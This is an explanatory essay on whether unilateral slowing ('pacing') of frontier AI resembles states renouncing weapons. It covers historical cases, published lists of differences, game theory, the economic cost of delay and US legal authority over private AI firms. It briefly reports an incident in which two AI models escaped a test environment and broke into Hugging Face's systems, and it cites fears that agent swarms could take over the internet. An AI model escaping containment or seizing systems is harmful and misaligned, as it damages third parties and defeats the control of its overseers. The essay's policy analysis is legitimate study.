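# How slowing frontier AI alone differs from giving up weapons

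## What is being compared when AI restraint is set beside giving up weapons?

States have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa took apart its small nuclear arsenal around 1990. In the 2020s, this history of arms control became part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems now want to build them more slowly, and an obvious objection is that a country that slows down alone will fall behind the others. The weapons cases seem to offer evidence on this point, but how much depends on how closely AI resembles the weapons those states gave up.

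### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers, such as Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reserve the term for models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Either definition has to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can be more capable than any on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

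Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A thief who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only the chips to run it, whereas a spy who steals the design of a bomb still has to build the bomb.

Renunciation is a state's decision to end a weapons programme or give up a class of weapons. The nearest equivalent for AI, though a weaker one, is unilateral slowing, in which a country or company develops frontier AI more slowly than it could, without a matching commitment from rivals. In 2026 the usual word became pacing, which means running frontier research below full speed while continuing to use existing models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly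 as controlling when AIs above a set level of capability appear, either in the United States alone or internationally. Pacing can therefore be joint or unilateral. Most of its prominent supporters want joint pacing, which affects how much they can learn from the weapons cases.

### Three different decisions

People who compare AI with weapons often run together three decisions that have different owners, costs and rivals.

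A state that renounces a weapon gives up its own property. The government paid for the programme, its armed forces hold the weapons, and its leaders can order the work to end. Its rivals are other states, and the loss is mainly military.

A state that slows its AI firms restricts work it does not own, so it needs legal powers over companies. The slowdown hurts the firms' investors and customers as well as the armed forces. The state's rivals are foreign governments and the foreign companies that would gain from the delay.

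A firm can slow itself without a new law, but its closest competitors may be in the same city. A country's position depends on its fastest developer, so one American company could slow down without changing the American lead over China if another kept going. The firm that slowed would lose customers and staff while gaining the world little time. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' view of this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

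The weapons cases are most relevant to a government's choice. They are much weaker evidence about a company's choice, because no arms manufacturer in the usual cases decided on its own to stop.

### The weapons cases

| Who and when | What it gave up | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1950s | Its chemical weapons and their production | The Soviet Union went on producing them |
| Sweden, 1960s | Research that kept open the option of a nuclear bomb | The Soviet Union enlarged its nuclear arsenal |
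| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons, including existing stocks | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly expanded its own programme |
| United States, 1969–1987 | New production of chemical weapons, though not the stockpile | The Soviet Union went on producing until 1987 |
| Soviet Union, 1985–1987 | Nuclear test explosions | The United States went on testing |
| South Africa, around 1990 | Six finished nuclear bombs and the programme behind them | No neighbour had nuclear weapons, and none built them afterwards |
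| United States, from 1992 | Nuclear test explosions | Russia, which had already stopped, did not resume; France and China tested until 1996 |
| Ukraine, 1994–1996 | Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory | Russia took the warheads, and attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 |

Not all of these were purely unilateral. Ukraine gave up the warheads under an agreement with Russia and the United States, in return for compensation and security assurances, and Russia had kept operational control of them throughout. The American test moratorium of 1992 followed a Russian one. Some rivals kept what they had and others cheated, often for reasons that had little to do with the state that had shown restraint.

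Most of the cases nevertheless share five features. First, the state owned what it gave up. Second, what it gave up was discrete, such as a warhead, a stock of poison or a test explosion, which somebody could count, lock away or cancel. Third, it had little civilian value. Fourth, the technology spread slowly. Kissinger and Allison point out in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that there were still only nine nuclear-armed states almost eight decades after Hiroshima. Fifth, the military loss was modest, because the state had other weapons or faced no rival against whom it needed the ones it gave up.

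Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, however, that the chemical industry and civil nuclear power are large civilian sectors and only partly separable from the weapons. Ukraine also fits the last of the five badly. After the 2022 invasion, many people judged that giving up its warheads had been a grave loss, though it is uncertain whether Ukraine could ever have made them usable.

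Any list of renunciations also suffers from selection bias, because states give up the weapons they can most easily spare. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argue that no great power has ever forgone developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The table contains no counterexample. Sweden, South Africa and Ukraine were not great powers, and the United States had already developed biological weapons when it gave them up, and kept its nuclear arsenal. But their claim is about forgoing a technology altogether. A country that slows its frontier AI work keeps the models it has and goes on making better ones, so even if the claim held in every historical case, it would not settle whether a great power would accept a slowdown.

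### Published lists of differences

Several writers have listed how AI differs from weapons, nearly always comparing it with nuclear weapons and asking whether an international regime could work. Their lists are also useful for thinking about unilateral slowing, but their conclusions do not always apply to it.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in an online magazine, names three differences, one of which is generality. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is still the bomb. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every sector and is not itself a weapon.

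The essay next considers excludability, the economists' term for how far someone can keep others from getting a resource. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the states that control those materials can refuse to supply them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is compute. A handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The essay concludes that AI has no input that one group can reliably withhold from another.

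The essay's last difference is that AI's strategic value is continuous, while that of nuclear weapons is binary. Even an old, crude bomb changes a state's standing, but AI's usefulness depends on how well it performs, as with the combustion engine or electricity. The essay's one exception is a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI's value binary too.

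Kissinger and Allison also give three differences, which overlap less with this list than one might expect. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, and Kissinger and Allison expect competing firms to give too little weight to national interests. Nuclear weapons are physical and countable, whereas AI is digital and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. AI also advances and spreads too fast for lengthy negotiations, while arms control took decades. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat these three and add a reason why the digital form matters so much: weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and there is no comparable method for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance.

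The point about speed shows why the purpose of a list matters. Kissinger and Allison cite the speed of AI progress as a reason against long treaty talks. A government that acts alone has no talks to wait for, so speed could equally be a reason for going first. But the faster progress is, the more of it that government gives up with each month of delay.

Dasdan gives the longest list, rating chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons and AI on eight dimensions: strategic value, the convergence of military and economic motives, dual use (whether the same technology serves civilian and military purposes), verification, reputational cost, the availability of substitutes, barriers to entry, and time scale. Dasdan rates AI as less favourable for coordination than the weapons on most of them, and thinks the most important obstacle is that nobody can restrict military AI without also restricting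 economically valuable AI. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgments and concern a future AI at or above human level in general. The shorter lists omit reputational cost. Chemical and biological weapons carry a taboo, so a state could gain some credit by renouncing them, while leadership in AI brings prestige and restraint may look like weakness.

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. These works justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies are potentially transformative, dual-use and strategically important, came from scientific breakthroughs, and could cause harm on a large scale. The recurring differences are AI's intangible form, its speed, the dominance of private industry, the difficulty of verification, and the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

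Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the resemblance is poor. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition, warnings about policies that failed, and precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a way of thinking, but it does not justify predicting that a country that slows AI will fare as well as one that scrapped a weapon. The review sorts its 43 works under four headings: the early history of the technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Unilateral renunciation is not one of them, and scholars seem to have given it much less attention than treaties and inspectorates.

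### Why the question is live

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They also say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

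The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By a count that thezvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. The letter therefore had strong support among senior people, but most of the staff counted had not signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some critics thought the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine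 ordinary security problems. But thezvi considered the vagueness deliberate and sensible, because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which suggested to him that a more capable swarm of AI agents, no better behaved than the one involved, might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. Under his proposal for pacing, companies would continue training but take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders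 would confirm that they had.

The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law may forbid competitors to coordinate.
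3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as each side can verify compliance.

Only the first of Amodei's three steps is unilateral, and it concerns inspection. He does not propose in any of them that Anthropic or the United States slow down while everyone else carries on.

Competitors responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies came out for a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support.

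American politicians were much less receptive. President Donald Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established firms from newer ones, and added that a company frightened by its own models was free to slow down without "anyone else's permission". Johnson was objecting to a country slowing alone, while Sacks was talking about a company. One can accept Sacks's point and still think that a single firm's restraint would achieve very little. On 30 November Amodei published a second letter, which set out five kinds of regulation for frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly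 outside Anthropic.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes several Chinese analysts who see both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as attempts to preserve American dominance. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would actually slow down, since each wants the others to do it. The article quotes nobody who disagrees, but Amodei's essay gives some grounds for their suspicion, because it also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson was milder, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for joint development of AI for good.

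This distrust has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and one explanation in Hatz's review is that Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to entrench American dominance. A rival that sees restraint as a manoeuvre is unlikely to reciprocate. This is a bigger problem for people who hope a unilateral step will lead to a joint one than for people who think the step is worth taking even if no one follows.

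### A test for each difference

The prisoner's dilemma, which both journalists and companies invoke, helps to sort these arguments. In the standard notation, which Dasdan uses, two rivals each choose between restraint and advance. T is the payoff to one that advances while the other holds back, R the payoff to each when both hold back, P the payoff when both advance, and S the payoff to one that holds back alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

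T > R > P > S.

Each side then does better by advancing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Dasdan argues that this ordering of preferences is plausible for frontier AI but does not claim to have established it, and cites a formal model in which it holds only under some assumptions.

A country that expects its rivals to press on only needs to compare S and P. It gains by slowing alone only if S is greater than P, which the ordering above rules out. States that gave up weapons while their rivals kept theirs presumably did not see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. A weapon may be of little use, so that a state loses little by giving it up, or it may endanger the state that keeps it.

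Ownership, visibility, speed of spread and the other features on the published lists matter because they change S and P or what a rival is likely to do. A long list of differences does not by itself show that they have these effects. For each feature, one has to ask how it helped or hindered restraint in the weapons cases, whether AI shares it, and, if not, whether the difference makes restraint easier or harder.

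AI Frontiers gives the continuous value of AI, which increases by degrees, as a reason to distrust the nuclear comparison. The bomb's all-or-nothing value made it so hard to forgo when a rival had one, whereas a country whose AI is a few months behind keeps most of the benefit. In that respect, the difference makes restraint easier. It also makes restraint harder, because a technology that improves by degrees has no obvious point at which to stop.

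## What does a country give up when the technology also runs its economy?

A nuclear warhead produces nothing that anyone can buy. The state pays to guard, maintain and eventually replace it, and a government that scraps its warheads can usually spend that money on something else after paying to dismantle them. The country loses some security and perhaps some standing, and the weapons plants cut jobs, but the rest of the economy works as well as before.

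Some of the weapons were closely related to civilian technologies, but governments could keep those technologies. South Africa went on running its nuclear power station near Cape Town after it dismantled its bombs, and the United States kept its vaccine and drug industries after it renounced biological weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly banned the acquisition of weapons but let states go on making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, if they accepted inspections.

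Such a line is much harder to draw through frontier AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that one model might write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in a single day without changing anything an inspector could count. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already work with frontier AI companies to build military applications on those companies' models.

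Economists call a technology with such a wide reach a general-purpose technology. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, give three characteristics of one: it spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. They say AI appears to have all three.

### Why AI is a hard case for arms agreements

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so knowing that a technology is dual-use is not enough to tell whether states can agree to limit it. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two variables instead.

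Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it between the two uses. An outsider can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks just like one that enriches it for bombs.

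Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it depends partly on how cheap the technology is. Nuclear technology has low integration because it serves only a few military missions and generates some electricity. Aircraft and ships have high integration.

Each variable affects a different part of an agreement. When outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart, states need more monitoring to catch a cheat. When a technology is everywhere, monitoring becomes more dangerous, because inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn about many other military and commercial systems. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two into four predictions:

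| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with little need for inspections (long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects: states use their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow field (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" in which states reject most options (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970) |

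They tested the predictions on 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. Rockets are an especially informative example, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

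Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control by treaty as their uses grew. In the 1960s they had few uses and their purposes were easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did without inspections. A decade later, both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

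Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, so checking its purpose would require access to its inner workings. But AI will be part of so many other systems that states will refuse to grant that access. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

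The forecast is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the number of cases suggests. The study's 24 technologies do not include AI, and it leaves out those that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. Only five cases fall in the dead zone. States seem never to have tried to limit one of them, motor vehicles, and they signed a treaty on another, modern biotechnology, although it had no means of verification. That leaves three technologies for which states considered limits and agreed on none.

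### What still applies when a country acts alone

Both problems in this theory arise when one state has to check another's promise. A country that slows on its own needs no inspectors, unless it wants to prove to others that it has slowed. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards, yet the United States decided in 1969 to give up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The theory does help explain how the Soviet Union could hide a weapons programme under the treaty that followed.

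The theory's premise that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses also applies to a country acting alone. If a technology is highly integrated into the economy, restraint causes large economic losses whether or not anyone inspects it. Distinguishability matters less, because a government knows what its own programmes are for, but it must be able to stop the dangerous work without stopping the useful work. A foreign observer may be unable to tell what an enrichment plant is for, but its owner can decide not to build a bomb. Countries could likewise give up biological weapons and keep their drug industries, which did not need them.

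Supporters of pacing worry about general abilities, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research. The training that produces those abilities also makes a model better at commercial programming. A government can forbid particular uses, but it cannot hold back a model's dangerous skills while the rest improve. In this respect, restraint is harder with AI than with any of the weapons that states gave up, and how much harder depends on how much AI is worth to the economy.

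### AI's economic weight

Spending on AI is already large enough to affect national growth figures. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to AI construction and software. In the first estimate, business investment rose at a rate of 12.7 per cent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

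However, much of the equipment comes from abroad, and gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI-related investment added. The boom also takes resources from other industries. Baker notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that builders are scarce in parts of the country and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. A slowdown would release some of those workers and materials, so its net cost would be smaller than it appears from the investment figures.

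Companies invest in the hope of later returns. A sudden fall in AI investment could shake financial markets, but the lasting loss to a country would be the benefits of using AI, which so far are hard to find in the data. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

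The Federal Reserve economists reach a similar conclusion. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has older causes. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though aggregate data don't clearly show an effect.

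The executives in the survey expect more from AI than it has delivered so far. They predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent. Longer-term forecasts vary widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that two well-known 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula but reached very different answers because they made different assumptions.

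A country that slowed down would keep the gains it already has and postpone future ones, and the forecasters disagree about those future gains. The weak results so far therefore don't show that it would lose little.

### The cost of a one-year delay

When a country paces frontier AI, its loss is that each improvement arrives later. Existing models stay in use, and firms can go on building products on them. Of the three characteristics of a general-purpose technology, pacing directly affects only continued improvement. Opponents of a slowdown often speak as if it would forfeit the benefits of AI, which would be true of a ban.

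A simple example shows what this means. Let B(t) be the annual benefit from AI in year t if development continues at full speed. If the whole path slips by a year, the country receives B(t − 1) in year t, so its loss that year is B(t) − B(t − 1). Over T years the intermediate terms cancel out:

[B(1) − B(0)] + [B(2) − B(1)] + … + [B(T) − B(T − 1)] = B(T) − B(0).

A one-year delay costs a country the annual benefit at the end of the period minus the annual benefit today. If AI is now worth $100 billion a year and that value rises by $100 billion each year, the benefits over the next five years add up to $2,000 billion. A one-year delay would cost $500 billion of that, and a permanent freeze at today's level would cost $1,500 billion. If the annual benefit doubles each year instead, the delay would cost half of a much larger total.

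This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that nothing improves during the year of delay. AI of a given ability quickly becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold a year two years later. As costs fall, tasks that were too expensive to automate become worth automating, so the benefits of today's abilities can keep growing during the delay.

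Suppose this wider use adds $50 billion a year to the benefits, with or without a delay. A delay then postpones only the gains from better models.

| Path of annual benefits | Five-year total at full speed | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss if wider use continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by $100 billion a year | $2,000 billion | $500 billion (25%) | $250 billion (12.5%) |
| Double every year | $6,200 billion | $3,100 billion (50%) | $2,850 billion (46%) |

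On the steady path, wider use halves the cost of delay. On the steep path, wider use hardly reduces that cost, because nearly all the growth comes from models that do not exist yet. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, who are often also the people who consider it most dangerous, should therefore expect a delay to be very expensive.

Wider use may not do as much as this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) uses posted prices and finds that the price of AI, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year, which is far slower than Epoch AI's figure. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate more text for each task. Part of the price fall also comes from new models. The cheap result on the science test came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released long after the model that first achieved that score. A rule against all training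 would block such improvements, while a limit on only the most capable models would allow them. Some work is also beyond today's models at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the best available, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*).

The executives' forecast gives a rough idea of what a delay would cost. They expect AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over three years, or about 0.27 per cent a year. In an economy that produces $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that is about $80 billion. If all of this gain depended on new models, a one-year delay would cost about $80 billion in each year that the growth lasted. The delay would cost more if AI raised output by much more than the executives expect.

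*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models in more detail what AI customers give up. In the model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same path of development it would have taken at full speed. Because its supply of chips keeps growing, the delayed development takes a smaller share of them. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its compute for capabilities research instead of half.

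The cheapest version of this policy lasts 7.5 months before development resumes and costs customers 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. A harsher version, for the case in which safety research is much less productive, costs them 13 per cent over five years, including all of the value in the first two, and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But the 75 per cent comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, not from data, and Gan leaves rivals out of the model. The model is still useful for showing that even a severe interruption can cost a small share of the five-year total, because most of the value comes late. Both versions also take computing power away from customers, which pacing need not do.

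### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to accidents

Delayed cures are a stronger objection to slowing down than lost money. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a reason for urgency. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay means many people die who would otherwise have lived.

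The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, so in his models accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often worthwhile. To those who warn that AI will kill everyone, he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

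*Optimal timing for superintelligence* argues less strongly for haste than this suggests. For many settings of the models, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also counts only the interests of people who already exist. When readers questioned this choice in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he replied that he would not argue that it was the correct stance.

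Even if only existing people count, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. About 60 million people die each year, out of about eight billion. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean as many expected deaths as a 0.75 per cent chance of killing everyone. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom can both want existing people to live longer and still disagree about when superintelligence should arrive, because they judge the risk differently.

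Supporters of pacing also reply that accidents destroy economic value. Amodei estimates that the internet takeover he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if a delay made a $300 billion accident ten percentage points less likely, it would save $30 billion on average, less than the $80 billion a year lost in the example above. Delay makes economic sense only if accidents would be much larger, which Amodei expects as models become more capable, or if the loss from waiting is smaller, which is likely if existing models keep spreading.

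All these sums are for a worldwide delay. When only one country slows, its citizens may still get cures and cheaper services that foreign companies develop, so they lose less than they would in a worldwide delay. They also gain less safety, because foreign models can still cause accidents.

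## Can a government stop work that private firms do?

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons programme. The army owned the laboratories in Maryland and the production plant in Arkansas, its staff took his orders, and no outside investor stood to lose money. F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to South Africa's nuclear weapons programme soon after he became president in 1989. Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992 by attaching a moratorium to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed despite his objections. These governments could end the programmes by order or through the budget because they owned them.

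Private companies did much of the work in the American weapons programmes, often in government-owned plants. But the government was the only customer for a warhead or a germ weapon, so the work ended when it stopped buying. Frontier AI companies sell mainly to private customers, so they would go on training models even if every federal agency cancelled its contracts.

### What the law can reach

In the United States, the firmest legal basis for slowing private companies would be a new statute. AI Futures Project suggests four rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder rule might reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research.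 Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors judge whether each company stayed below it.

AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to pace AI development today with almost no preparation. That may be right administratively, but it leaves open who has the authority to give the order. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power would deal with a dangerous system but would not control how fast companies build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for more,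 including speed limits that would keep AI from completely taking over the work of building its successors. Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Companies could challenge a statute as a restriction on speech or as a seizure of property without compensation. The property claim looks weak, because courts have usually let Congress regulate dangerous industries even at heavy cost to their owners. The speech claim would be stronger against a law that banned publishing weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

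Without Congress, a president would have to stretch older laws. LawAI's 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, lists several, including export regulations, that might achieve part of what a licensing system would. It concludes, however, that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether a president could even force companies to submit their models for testing. It quickly dismisses the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act because courts would probably not accept the interpretations this would require.

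Ball and Frazier think the Defense Production Act of 1950 also fits badly, though it looks more promising. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them first. Title III supports the production of critical goods with loans and grants. Title VII lets the government gather information from industry and sponsor voluntary agreements between companies that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Congress wrote the act to get more out of industry in an emergency, whereas pacing would require companies to do less. Title I also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and a president might try to use this power to move chips away from training. The companies would surely sue, and they could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from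 Congress.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get more from Anthropic. He told Amodei that he could use it to obtain the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The dispute also shows the limits of contract terms. An agency can make safety practices a condition of buying a model, but a company that refuses loses only that customer. If the government then punishes the company, the punishment may be illegal. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

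Despite these doubts, something close to licensing had appeared by the autumn of 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June, under which developers may give federal agencies confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). The scheme was voluntary, but by October Conner (2026) was calling it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

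Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Informal pressure of this kind is hard to challenge in court but easy for the next president to drop. Trump himself rescinded a Biden order that used the Defense Production Act to require testing of AI models. The lack of clear rules also causes day-to-day problems. Shivaram (2026), in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, reported widespread uncertainty in June about the administration's authority to suspend AI technology.

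Reviewing models before release would do little to slow research, because a company could pass every review on time and still use its newest model internally to build the next one.

### Investors, customers and staff

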